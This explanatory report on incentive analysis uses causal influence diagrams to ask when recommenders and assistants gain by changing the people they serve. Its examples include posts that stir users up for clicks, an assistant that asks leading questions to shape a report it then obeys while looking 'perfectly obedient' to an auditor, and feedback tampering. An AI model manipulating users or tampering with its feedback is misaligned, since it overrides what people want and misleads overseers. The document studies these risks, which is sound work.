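# Incentive analysis of manipulation by AI systems

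## Background: how a system can gain from changing a person

Developers train many AI systems to increase a score based on something they can count, such as clicks, minutes watched or a thumbs-up from the user. If the score depends on how a person behaves, the system can raise it by serving the person better or by changing the person into someone who yields a higher score. Incentive analysis is a method for working out, from the structure of the setup and before anyone has run the system, whether changing the person would raise the score. Its main tool is the causal influence diagram, a drawing of the system's decision problem in which arrows represent cause and effect.

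The usual example is a recommender, the software that chooses which posts a social media user sees next. A recommender rewarded for each click can learn what the user already likes and show more of it, as its developers intended. It can also show posts that make the user angrier or more partisan, if angry partisans click more. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe this choice for a system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can make better predictions, or it can change its users so that they become easier to predict. They call the second a form of cheating and trace it to the developers, who specified the goal but not how the system should reach it.

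A group of users can change without any one user changing. A news outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away, which shifts the average reader even if nobody changes their mind. The same stories may also change what a given reader is interested in. Krueger and colleagues treat these as separate kinds of shift, and either can raise the score. Only the second involves a changed person, but both can make an audience more extreme, so a more extreme audience doesn't by itself show that anyone has changed.

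### Russell's worry

The familiar form of this argument comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers on keeping control of AI. Social media companies typically design their content-selection algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that the user clicks on an item. Russell argues that the best way to do this is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply show people what they like, since a predictable user will click on what the algorithm shows them. He adds the empirical premise that people with more extreme political views are more predictable in what they click on. In his view, the consequences include the resurgence of fascism and the dissolution of the social contract that underpins democracies. Russell sees this as an early example of a wider fault in AI, the practice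 of giving a machine a fixed objective and letting it optimise. He cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want.

Russell makes three claims in about a paragraph, and each needs a different kind of support. The first is that a click-maximiser would gain by shifting its users' opinions. This is a claim about a decision problem, and we can check it on paper once we agree on the causes and effects. The second, that real algorithms have learned to do so, is a claim about software. The third, that politics changed as a result, is a claim about recent history.

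A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, granted the first claim and asked for evidence of the second. It suggested that making people more predictable is probably hard, so any gain from doing so would be difficult to distinguish from noise and much smaller than the gain from showing people what they would click on anyway. The post also distinguished preferences from information. Introducing somebody to a new YouTube channel makes them more predictable, because they become more likely to click on its next video, but their preferences may not have changed. One reply pointed to a paper on Facebook's experiments with using deep reinforcement learning, a method that can take later rewards into account, to decide which notifications to send. Those experiments are a reason to think some deployed systems could gain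 from changing their users, though they are not evidence that any user changed.

### Decisions, policies and arrows

We need a few terms to state the first claim exactly. The *decision* is whatever the system chooses, here the posts to show. A *policy* is the rule it uses to choose, given what it observes at the time, such as "football for people who follow football clubs, news for everyone else." The same policy can earn different scores on different days, so we judge it by its *expected score*, the average over everything that might happen, weighted by how likely each outcome is. An *optimal policy* is one whose expected score no other policy beats.

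Suppose a recommender can show a user either a week of political posts or a week of apolitical ones. A calm user clicks on ten apolitical posts or eight political ones. Apolitical posts leave the user calm, but political posts leave half of all users heated, and a heated user clicks on sixteen political posts. The expected score for the political week is then 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 16 = 12 clicks, against 10 for the apolitical week. The optimal policy is to show political posts, even though the user was calm at first and, in that state, would have clicked on more of the apolitical ones.

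A *causal arrow* from one variable to another means that the first has an effect on the second. The arrow is defined in terms of an *intervention*, in which somebody sets a variable by hand and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. Variables downstream of the intervention may change, but those upstream do not. Correlation has no such direction. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that rain and wet ground are each evidence of the other, but the influence runs only from rain to wet ground. Wetting the ground with a hose, for example, does not make rain more likely.

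An intervention also stops the variable's usual causes from affecting it. Suppose we could keep the user calm no matter which posts they saw. In the invented example, political posts would then get 8 clicks and the apolitical week 10, so the optimal policy would switch to apolitical posts. The whole advantage of the political posts therefore comes from the change they make in the user.

A causal influence diagram combines these ideas using three types of node. *Decision nodes*, usually squares, are the system's choices. *Utility nodes*, usually diamonds, are the score. *Chance nodes*, circles or rounded boxes, are everything else that matters to the problem. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat (the decision) to improve the person's fitness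 (the utility). The right number depends on how active the person is. The system cannot measure activity, so it uses the step count from a fitness tracker. Activity and step count are both chance nodes. The arrow from step count to the decision is called an information link, which means that the system knows the step count when it chooses.

Such a drawing contains no quantities. To calculate figures like 12 and 10, an analyst has to add, for every node except the decision, the probability of each value given the values of the nodes that point to it. A policy supplies the probabilities for the decision node. Much of the theory concerns what follows from the arrows alone, whatever the numbers are.

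### The recommender diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, drew the recommender in this way. The decision node is the choice of posts and the utility node is clicks. Between them lies the user, whom the diagram splits in two: the *original opinion*, which the user held before the system did anything, and the *influenced opinion*, which the user holds after seeing the posts. The arrows that matter are these:

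- posts → clicks, because some posts attract more clicks than others from the very same person;
- posts → influenced opinion, because reading things can change minds;
- influenced opinion → clicks, because what people think affects what they click on;
- original opinion → influenced opinion, because people do not start from nothing.

The published version has one more node, for the system's model of the user's opinions, which informs the choice of posts. No arrow runs from the posts back to the user's original opinion, so the system cannot control it. Giving the original and later opinions separate nodes also avoids loops, which these diagrams may not contain. In life, opinions and feeds shape each other for years, so a diagram gives the same thing a separate node at each moment of interest.

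Posts can affect clicks directly, which is the service the developers meant to provide, or through the influenced opinion. A variable on either route can be subject to an instrumental control incentive, or *control incentive* for short, meaning that the decision can change the expected score through that variable.

Systems other than feeds can also gain from changing people. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues describes a question-answering system that is rewarded when its answers prove correct. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and the company may fail for that reason. The system then earns its reward by changing what investors believe, without anyone clicking on anything.

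### Where the method came from

Influence diagrams were first used to help people make decisions. Everitt and his co-authors credit them to Howard and Matheson in 1984. Analysts used them to work out, among other things, how much a piece of information is worth before a choice, a question that goes back to Howard in 1966. The 2019 paper, written at DeepMind, asked such questions about machines, including which variables a system might have an incentive to observe and which to control. A year later, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) criticized its definitions for including things that a system could never bring about. Under those definitions, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, though no move could cause this. The 2020 definitions covered only what the system's decision can influence or respond to.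 Late that year Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt founded a working group on the subject, according to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, where Carey worked. The 2021 paper merged the two earlier lines of work and described the change of purpose, from helping people decide to predicting what trained systems will do, as inverting the perspective. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, explains that "observation incentive" became "value of information", "intervention incentive" became "value of control", and "control incentive" became "instrumental control incentive", to distinguish control as a means from control as a by-product. More recently, *MONA* (2025) applies the 2021 criterion for control incentives to a training method, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the diagrams to examine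 whether any training scheme can guarantee that a system honestly reports what it believes.

### From an incentive to behaviour

The method is appealing because it requires no knowledge of a system's internal workings. A chess player has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen, and a pilot has an incentive to reach a safe altitude. Carey and colleagues observe that this is true of both people and programs. Anyone who knows the task can predict a good deal about how a competent player or pilot will act. They call such prediction imperfect, and it assumes that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goal. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the analysis descriptive, meaning that it identifies what the agent has an incentive to do, given a causal graph. A trained system's actual behavior also depends on how it learned.

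Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise the score. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner does perform the behaviour.

A waiter can illustrate all four. Tips rise with the size of the bill, so the waiter earns more by topping up wine glasses. The incentive is present whether or not the waiter has noticed it. If the tips arrive as one lump sum at the end of the month, the waiter can't learn from experience that they depend on the wine, and the incentive is hidden. If each table tips as it leaves, a waiter with enough experience can find the pattern, and the incentive is revealed. The incentive is pursued once the waiter acts on it by topping up glasses.

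Similarly, if some types of user are easier to predict than others, a recommender has an incentive to drive the difficult ones away. This incentive may be hidden from an algorithm that learns only from the immediate result of each recommendation, because its training may never take account of who stopped coming back. Adding a second training process that compares several copies of the recommender after a long run and keeps the best scorers may reveal the incentive, even though the scoring rule is unchanged. The system still may not pursue it, because which posts drive people away may be too hard to learn, or some other way of raising the score may work better.

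Inferring one stage from another is therefore risky. If a system does not change its users, the incentive may be absent, hidden, or revealed to a system with too little capacity or training to act on it. Krueger and colleagues warn that these cases are hard to distinguish by experiment. A change in users does not prove that there was an incentive either, since a recommender might shift opinions as a side effect, even if its score does not depend on the shift. Such changes can still happen by accident when the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues think this is often appropriate, because people also change their minds after hearing a good argument, and a system with an incentive to keep preferences fixed would work against that too.

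Russell's political story holds only if real systems pursued an incentive to change people on a large scale. A diagram can show at most that such an incentive is present, and only if its arrows are right and the numbers behind them are of the right kind. From here on, this report examines the evidence on each of the later stages, which ranges from simulated users to experiments on language models and studies of products that people use every day. Even if a system pursues the incentive, the result might not be manipulation, which has the working definition of influencing a person in a wrongful way. Accounts differ on whether manipulation also requires intent, covertness or harm.

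## What a causal diagram proves about control incentives

A user's opinion has *value of control* for a recommender if the recommender would score higher if it could set that opinion directly. Decision analysts have used this concept since the 1980s. A control incentive is narrower because it requires the system's actual decision, which posts to show, to change the score by changing the opinion.

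### Value of control

To test a variable *X* for value of control, start with the best expected score that any policy can reach. Then let the system choose a new rule for *X* along with its policy. The new rule can use only the inputs that *X* already had, so the arrows in the diagram stay as they are. *X* has positive value of control if the best score rises:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;<\; \max_{\pi,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g}]$$

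Here π is the policy, *U* is the score, *g* is the new rule for *X*, and *U* with the subscript *g* is the score after *g* replaces the old rule.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives the example of a player who earns one point for guessing how a fair coin has landed, without seeing it. The player can expect at most half a point. A player who could also set the coin would turn it heads up every time, guess heads, and earn the full point. The value of control over the coin is therefore 0.5.

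We can often rule out value of control from the arrows alone. A *directed path* is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, and a variable with no directed path to the score can't have value of control. Ross Shachter published that rule in 1986. Everitt and colleagues sharpened it by first deleting any information link that an optimal policy can ignore. In an example from a post on incentives by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, Mr Jones decides whether to water his lawn after seeing the weather forecast and checking whether the newspaper has come. His score is the greenness of the grass. He might gain from controlling the weather, which affects the grass, or from controlling the forecast, by making it more accurate. The newspaper can affect the grass only through his decision to water, and he has no reason to base that decision on it. Once we delete the link from the newspaper to the decision,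 the newspaper has no directed path to the score, so it can't have value of control.

In the recommender diagram, every node apart from the posts has a path to clicks, so each can have value of control. This includes the user's original opinion, because the recommender might get more clicks if users had started with different opinions, even though its posts can't change what they started with.

### The definition of a control incentive

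In their post, Everitt and colleagues suggest testing for a control incentive on *X* by imagining that the system has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through *X*, and the other affects it in every other way. We hold the second copy at the system's actual choice and change the first. If the expected score changes, there is a control incentive on *X*. The test uses the influence the system already has over *X*, because giving it complete control would test for value of control instead.

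The two-copies test compares what the same user would do in two situations, and the arrows and probabilities we have used so far don't determine that. To make the test exact, Everitt and colleagues use a *structural causal model*, in which each variable is a fixed function of the variables that point to it and a random term. The random term stands for everything the diagram leaves out, such as how well the user slept. Once we fix all the random terms, we have a particular user on a particular day, and everything else follows from the posts.

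Let *d* be some alternative to the decision that the system really makes. We then calculate a hypothetical score in three steps:

1. For this user on this day, work out what value *X* would have taken if the decision had been *d*.
2. Go back to the real decision, and set *X* by hand to the value from step 1.
3. Let everything downstream of *X* follow, and read off the score.

The result is a *nested counterfactual*, a "what if" inside another "what if". We write it as *U* with the subscript *X*, which itself has the subscript *d*. Suppose the real decision is to show political posts and *d* is to show apolitical ones. The nested counterfactual is then the number of clicks the political posts would get from this user if the user held the opinion that apolitical posts would have produced.

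The definition compares the average of this hypothetical score with the average of the real one. There is a control incentive on *X* in a situation *o* if, for every optimal policy π*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid o\,] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid o\,]$$

The formula means that, given what the system observes, the expected score would differ from its actual value if *X* were as it would have been under *d* and the decision were otherwise unchanged. The published definition doesn't specify which *d* it means. It can't mean every *d*, because *d* might be the decision the policy takes, and then the two expected scores would be equal. The paper's proof needs only one alternative decision that makes a difference, so we should read the formula as holding for some *d*.

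Statisticians call this comparison a *natural indirect effect*, a term Everitt and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose a training course raises people's wages, partly because they learn something and partly because they make useful contacts. The indirect effect through contacts is how much their wages would change if they kept everything they learned but had only the contacts they would have made without the course. There is a control incentive on *X* when, under every optimal policy, the decision has a natural indirect effect on the score through *X*.

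### The path theorem

Calculating either side of the formula takes numbers that developers seldom have. The central result of Everitt and colleagues lets an analyst do without them in some cases. A diagram admits a control incentive on *X* if and only if it has a directed path that runs from the decision through *X* to the score:

decision → … → *X* → … → score

A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one set of numbers consistent with its arrows produces that incentive. *X* can also be the last node on the path, which is the score itself.

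To prove the "only if" half, suppose there is no such path. Then either no chain of arrows leads from the decision to *X*, or none leads from *X* to the score. If the decision can't reach *X*, then *X* would have the same value under *d* as it actually has, for every user on every day, so setting it by hand to that value changes nothing. If *X* can't reach the score, setting *X* to any value leaves the score the same. In both cases the hypothetical score equals the real score for each user, so the averages are equal too. The proof doesn't depend on particular numbers or on the policy being optimal, so the conclusion holds for any numbers and any policy.

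The proof of the "if" half assumes that the path exists and needs only one set of numbers that produces the incentive. In the example it uses, the decision is either 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the node before it, and every node off the path stays at 0. The system's choice is copied along the path to the score, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which earns 1. If *X* is then given the value it would have had if the system had chosen 0, the nodes after *X* copy that 0, and the score falls from 1 to 0. The two sides of the formula differ, so there is a control incentive on *X*.

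Carey proves the same theorem for groups of variables. A developer worried about a user's opinions, moods and habits can test them together, and a control incentive on the group is possible only if at least one of them is on a path from the decision to the score. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome is on such a path, although intention concerns the system's reasons for choosing its policy.

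In the recommender diagram, the path theorem separates things that would merely help the system from things it can gain by influencing:

| Node | Can it have value of control? | Can there be a control incentive on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinion | Yes | No, because the posts can't reach it |
| System's model of the user's opinions | Yes | No, because the system forms it before choosing posts |
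| Influenced opinion | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks | Yes | Yes |

For the diagram to rule out an incentive to control a person's opinion, developers have to break the path that runs from the system's output through that opinion to the score. What people read will still influence them, so this usually means changing the score to one that doesn't depend on the opinion.

A missing path is much more informative than a present one. If no path runs from posts through opinion to score, the system cannot gain anything by changing users' opinions, whatever the users are like. If there is a path, we know only that the system could gain this way with some possible users. The proof uses an unrealistic example, in which people copy whatever they see. Concluding from the diagram that recommenders gain from changing opinions therefore requires a further assumption about how strongly posts affect real users' opinions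 and how those opinions affect the score.

The "if" half of the proof shows that no test that looks only at arrows can do better. Wherever the path exists, some numbers produce the incentive, so an analyst needs other facts to rule it out. How often realistic numbers produce it is an open question. Carey suggests it might be settled with the kind of argument statisticians have used to show that connected variables are almost always correlated. It seems likely that the incentive is almost always present where the path exists, because it disappears only when the two sides of the formula match exactly, and exact matches are rare. But control incentives would then be so common that finding one would tell us little until we knew its size.

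### A worked example

Suppose a recommender can show a user either balanced posts, which leave the user calm, or provocative posts, which stir the user up. The number of clicks depends on both the posts and the user's state. The first column of numbers below gives the basic case, and the other two give variants.

| | Basic case | Stirred users click less | Opinion has no effect on clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
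| Balanced posts, calm user | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Provocative posts, calm user | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Balanced posts, stirred user | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Provocative posts, stirred user | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| **Best posts to show** | Provocative | Balanced | Provocative |
| **Incentive test** | 8 against 4 | 5 against 3 | 6 against 6 |
| **Control incentive on opinion?** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **State of the user afterwards** | Stirred | Calm | Stirred |

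In the basic case, balanced posts keep the user calm and get 5 clicks, while provocative posts stir the user and get 8, so the optimal policy is to show provocative posts. To test for a control incentive on opinion, we keep the provocative posts but give the user the calm opinion that balanced posts would have produced. This changes the number of clicks from 8 to 4, so the incentive is present.

If we hold the user's opinion at calm, as we did with the political posts earlier, balanced posts get 5 clicks and provocative posts get 4, so balanced posts become the best choice. When opinion can change, provocative posts have an overall advantage of 3 clicks. Their effect through opinion adds 4 clicks, and their direct effect subtracts 1 because a calm user prefers balanced posts.

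The value of control over the user's opinion is zero in the basic case, because the system already has all the control it could use. If it could set the user's state directly, its best option would be to stir up the user and show provocative posts, which would get the same 8 clicks it already gets. This is why Everitt and his co-authors couldn't define the control incentive by asking whether a system would benefit from more control.

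Now suppose that stirred users get fed up and click less, 3 times on balanced posts and 2 times on provocative ones. Balanced posts get 5 clicks from a calm user and provocative posts get 2 from a stirred one, so the optimal policy is to show balanced posts and leave the user's opinion alone. The control incentive remains, because clicks would fall from 5 to 3 if we kept the balanced posts but gave the user the opinion that provocative posts would have produced. In this case, the incentive is to keep the user calm. An auditor who knew only that there was a control incentive on opinion would not know whether the system gained from stirring users up or from keeping them calm.

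The formula uses "not equal" rather than "greater than", so a control incentive doesn't mean that influencing *X* raises the system's score. *The Reasons that Agents Act* describes the test as whether optimal policies "would benefit (or suffer)" from control over the variable. Suppose provocative posts get 9 clicks from a calm user and 7 from a stirred one, and balanced posts get 5 from a calm user. Provocative posts stir the user, but they are still the best choice because 7 beats 5. The test compares those 7 clicks with the 9 the system would get if the user stayed calm. The two differ, so there is a control incentive on opinion, even though stirring the user loses the system 2 clicks. A control incentive therefore doesn't establish that changing the user raised the score, even when the user did change.

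In the last variant, opinion has no effect on clicks. Every user, calm or stirred, clicks 6 times on provocative posts and 5 times on balanced ones. An analyst who drew the diagram before anyone had measured this would have included an arrow from opinion to clicks, so the diagram contains the path even though there is no incentive to change opinion. The optimal policy still shows provocative posts, because they get more clicks, and the user ends up stirred as a side effect. Carey describes a realistic version, in which the videos that persuade people happen to be ones they would have clicked on before their preferences changed.

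The best policy can therefore change people without a control incentive, or leave them as they were despite one. To predict whether it will change them, we need the numbers in the table as well as the arrows in the diagram.

### Optimal policies

The definition concerns optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. This matters little for the negative half of the theorem, because its proof works for any policy. If no path runs through the user's opinion, changing that opinion can't raise any system's score, whether or not the system is optimal. A suboptimal system may still act as if it could, for example because it learned from a coincidence in its training data. When the path does exist and the numbers do produce an incentive, the optimal policy shows only what sufficiently good training would lead to.

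Because the formula must hold for *every* optimal policy, a system can have no control incentive on the user's opinion and still learn to raise its score by changing it. Suppose the basic case had a third option, comic posts, which leave the user calm and get 8 clicks from anyone. Comic and provocative posts would then be equally good. Opinion makes no difference to the score under the policy of showing comic posts, so that optimal policy fails the test and, by definition, there is no control incentive on opinion. But provocative posts are still optimal, and training could easily settle on them. When an analyst works from numbers and finds no incentive, the system doesn't need to work through the user's opinion, but it may do so anyway. A missing path gives a stronger assurance, because then no policy can raise the score by changing the user's opinion.

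### One decision at a time

The theorem covers diagrams with a single decision, whereas a recommender makes thousands. Everitt and colleagues reply that one decision is enough to model much of machine learning, including supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict the right answer from examples, and bandit problems, in which it picks an action for each case and receives an immediate reward. A single decision can also model a longer process if we treat the choice of the whole policy as one decision made at the start. But the same group concedes in its later post that we can then no longer tell which of the individual choices the incentive belongs to.

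The alternative is to analyze one choice while holding the others fixed, but the answer then depends on what the others are. Carey's example is a lock that opens on the combination 9, 9. Someone who has entered a 9 has an incentive to control the second digit, but someone who has entered an 8 has none, because the lock will stay shut whatever they enter next. Similarly, suppose a recommender can stir users up in the first week and profit from it in the second. If its second-week policy is to show everyone gardening videos, it may gain nothing from stirring them up.

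Carey proves that the negative half of the theorem still holds when there are several decisions. If there is no path from one decision through *X* to the score when all the other decisions are treated as chance events, then no policy for those other decisions can create a control incentive on *X* at that decision. But a rival agent that watches the system's policy and adapts to it can pass on influence by a route that the diagram doesn't show, so a control incentive could arise where the single-agent theorem would rule it out.

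### Knowing the arrows

Everything so far assumes that the diagram is right. An arrow drawn by mistake does limited harm, since it can only add paths and make us suspect an incentive that isn't there. Leaving out a real arrow is worse, because we may then declare a system safe when it isn't. A cautious analyst will therefore include every doubtful arrow, but with enough arrows nearly every variable is on a path from the decision to the score, and the theorem then rules out few incentives.

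We may not be able to learn from usage data which arrows are real. This example is adapted from an appendix to the 2021 paper. Let a provocative post have the value 1 and a balanced post 0, and let a stirred user have the value 1 and a calm user 0. Provocative posts always stir the user, and balanced posts always leave the user calm. In the first world, the number of clicks is the post's value plus the user's. In the second, it is twice the post's value, and opinion has no effect. Provocative posts get 2 clicks and balanced posts get none in both worlds, so a company could log every click for years, under any policy for choosing posts, without learning which world it was in. Yet there is a control incentive on opinion only in the first world. To tell the two worlds apart, somebody would have to change the user's opinion by some means other than the posts and count the clicks.

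Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, which they say is common to all causal models. They reply that designers often know the arrows, because many of them follow from design choices about what a system observes and what it is scored on. An engineer can look up whether the score is a count of clicks or the answer to a survey, and whether the system has access to a user's history. The reply is weaker for the arrows that matter most to manipulation, because whether posts change opinions, and whether opinions change clicks, are facts about people that no engineer chose. It works best when a designer has made sure that nothing about the user's later state can affect the score, since the path is then broken even if posts do change opinions.

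Carey's thesis is more reserved, and lists the need for causal knowledge as one likely reason only a handful of researchers have used these concepts in practical experiments. Sometimes we know too little about the arrows to apply the theorem, and sometimes we have enough experimental data to calculate what we care about directly without it. The theorem is most useful between these extremes, when experts are sure what affects what but not by how much.

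Designers could also get the arrows from the system itself. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt argued in 2024 that an agent that copes well with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. Carey doubts that this will help designers soon. Real systems cope with only some changes, and what they have learned may be spread over millions of hard-to-read numerical weights.

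### How strong the incentive is

The theorem can exclude a control incentive or leave it open, but it doesn't measure the incentive's size. A difference of a thousandth of a click satisfies the definition as well as the difference between 8 and 4 clicks does. Everitt and colleagues present this as a consequence of using a method that needs no quantities, and they call the reliance on structure both a strength and a weakness. For Russell's worry about social media it is mostly a weakness, because the objection on the Effective Altruism Forum was about the size of the gain, and both sides could accept the same diagram.

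The difference between the two sides of the formula, 4 clicks in the basic case, is a natural measure of the incentive's size, but it is hard to estimate. Provocative posts always stir the user in that example, so the company's records contain only click counts of 5 and 8. The 4 clicks we compared with the 8 would come from a calm user looking at provocative posts, and nobody has observed such a user. If provocative posts stirred only some people, the records would include calm users who had seen them, but these would be the people who are hard to stir, and they may click differently from everyone else.

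Carey points out that the definitions of all these incentives compare the same person in situations that can't both happen, so no experiment can measure the difference without further assumptions. The formal model helps by assuming that the random terms behind different variables are independent. If they are, we can measure the difference correctly by combining averages from different groups of users. The assumption fails if some trait that the diagram leaves out, such as a hot temper, makes people both easier to provoke and more likely to click. Carey concludes that measuring the strength of an incentive with realistic data will require either independence assumptions like this one or new definitions that are easier to test.

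### What counts as a variable

A control incentive applies to a node, and the analyst chooses the nodes. The recommender diagram has a single node for the user's influenced opinion, which covers the user's beliefs, preferences and possibly mood. Suppose we replace it with two nodes, one for beliefs and one for preferences. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel, as in the Effective Altruism Forum example, may gain a belief without changing their preferences. If posts only ever worked this way, the new diagram would have a path through beliefs but none through preferences, so it would exclude a control incentive on preferences. The one-node diagram would also be correct, but it would admit a control incentive on "opinion", which a reader could easily take to mean that the system gains by changing what people want.

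If we split the node into beliefs and preferences, we again have to know which arrows to draw, because we must decide whether posts affect preferences separately from beliefs. The finer diagram also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, since a post that corrects a mistaken belief and a post that creates one both act through the same node.

The analyst also has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins. Carey illustrates this with Q-learning, in which a system learns to predict the total reward that will follow each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. We can draw the whole system as an agent that chooses actions to get reward. The next state of the world, which might be the user's state of mind, then lies on a path from the action to the reward, so the agent may have a control incentive on it. We can also draw the agent as only the part that picks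 the action with the highest prediction. Its score is the prediction itself, which depends on the present state and the action. The next state is no longer on a path to the score, and any influence on it becomes a side effect. Carey, who credits the example to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, observes that both diagrams describe the same physical system. The system's influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the reward whichever diagram we draw.

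In a 2023 post, Everitt, Fox and their colleagues discuss a closely related case, in which one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them. The actor behaves as though it were trying to control the state of the world, even though it fails the single-decision test for a control incentive. As a safeguard, they propose using that test only when no other part of the setup adapts to the imagined change. The critic does adapt, because its training keeps its scores in line with the real reward. A company that drew only the actor and took the critic's scores as given could truthfully report that its diagram contained no control incentive on the user's state of mind.

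## What a system must respond to, and the gain from shaping reports

A control incentive concerns variables that a decision can affect. A decision can't change what a person wanted before the system acted, but a good decision may still depend on it. There is a *response incentive* on a variable *X* if every optimal policy would decide differently in at least one case after an intervention that changes *X*.

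Carey and colleagues define this with the same structural causal model as the control incentive. Fix all the random terms at some setting ε. Let *D* be the system's decision, and let *D* with the subscript *x* be the decision the same policy would make if somebody set *X* to *x*. There is a response incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy, at least one choice of *x* and ε gives

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

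In one example, a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test decides whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer knows the number of graduate students in the class, which affects attendance, and has just read the reviews of a recent paper. Some students may also be ill on the day. Of these three variables, only the number of graduate students can be subject to a response incentive. The reviews don't help to predict test results, and the lecturer has to decide before finding out about any illness. Knowing about the illness would still be useful, so it has value of information.

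The test for a response incentive, which Everitt and colleagues put in its simplest form in 2021, again uses only the arrows:

1. For each thing the system observes, check whether the arrows allow it to carry any information about the score beyond what the decision and the other observations already provide. If they don't, delete the link from that observation to the decision.
2. In what remains, look for a directed path from *X* to the decision.

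The diagram admits a response incentive on *X* if and only if it has such a path. Mr Jones's newspaper is excluded at step 1 because it carries no information about the grass. As with control incentives, finding a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, but a missing path rules it out.

### Wanted and unwanted responses

Carey and colleagues first applied the test to fairness. They imagine a program that predicts a driver's risk of an accident from the driver's address and marital status. Race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents the authorities record. Marital status affects neither address nor recorded accidents. Age affects accidents, but none of the program's inputs depends on age. Only race passes the test, by the path race → address → prediction. A prediction is *counterfactually fair* to a trait if changing the person's trait would not have changed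 the prediction. They prove that some optimal predictor is counterfactually fair to a trait exactly when there is no response incentive on that trait. In their example, the most accurate predictors may all respond to race, even though race is not one of their inputs.

In other cases, designers want the system to respond. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a shutdown button, which is useful only if the system's behaviour depends on whether somebody has pressed it. But a response incentive on the button doesn't guarantee that the system will stop, because the definition requires only that the decision changes. A system that reacted to the button by locking the door would also satisfy it.

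A response incentive is not by itself a sign of manipulation. In the recommender diagram, there can be a response incentive on the user's original opinion, and the service depends on it, because without it football fans would get the same posts as everyone else. A con artist also responds closely to what a victim hopes for, so we need to know the purpose of the response to tell these cases apart.

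### Shaping a report that a later decision follows

The two incentives can combine when a system acts more than once. Suppose an assistant asks a person a question and then does one of two tasks, A or B. The person wants A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7. The assistant earns 10 points for doing A or 6 for doing B if the person reported wanting that task, and nothing otherwise. It can ask a neutral question, which gets a true report, or a leading question, which gets the report "A" with probability 0.9 whatever the person wants.

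| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the person reports "A" | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Expected score | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 |
| Chance that the person gets the task they want | 1 | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 |

The optimal policy is to ask the leading question and then do whatever the person reports.

The path theorem covers one decision, and the assistant makes two. Everitt and colleagues deal with such cases by giving the later decision a fixed policy. Here the natural one is "do the reported task". The choice of task then becomes an ordinary chance node that depends on the report, and only the question is left to decide. The diagram has this path:

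question → report → task → score

It therefore admits a control incentive on the report. To check that the incentive is present with these numbers, we keep the leading question but give the person the report that the neutral question would have produced. The expected score falls from 9.6 to 7.2, so the whole gain comes from changing the report.

The answer can depend on which later policy we fix, as with the combination lock. In this example we can safely fix the policy of doing the reported task, which is best after either question because it earns 10 or 6, while doing the other task earns 0. For the same reason, the assistant has a response incentive on the report at the second decision. It gains from shaping the report beforehand because it must then follow it.

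*MONA* applies the theorem to each action in a longer task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which counts later rewards too, each action has a path to every later state and reward, so the diagram admits a control incentive on all of them. *MONA*'s training method cuts these paths by scoring an action only on its immediate result and an overseer's approval. The points from the task would then give the assistant no reason to prefer the leading question.

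The leading question doesn't have to be very effective. A question that gets the report "A" with probability *p* has an average reward of 6 + 4*p*, which is higher than the neutral question's whenever *p* is above 0.3. The gain is proportional to how far *p* exceeds 0.3 and to the gap between the two tasks' rewards, 10 and 6, so there would be no gain if both tasks had the same reward.

The leading question, which earns more reward, also makes the assistant unresponsive to what the person wants. A person who wants B gets B after a neutral question, but after the leading question their report no longer depends on their preference, so the task the assistant does doesn't depend on it either. The assistant still always does what the person reports wanting, so an auditor who tested only the second decision would find it perfectly obedient.

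### Feedback tampering

In this example, a person's report determines which task earns points. Much of machine learning works similarly. A good *reward function*, the rule that turns outcomes into a score, is hard to write, so developers train one on people's judgments. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call it *feedback tampering* when the system influences this training or updating. They distinguish the intended reward function from the implemented one, which determines the reward the system receives.

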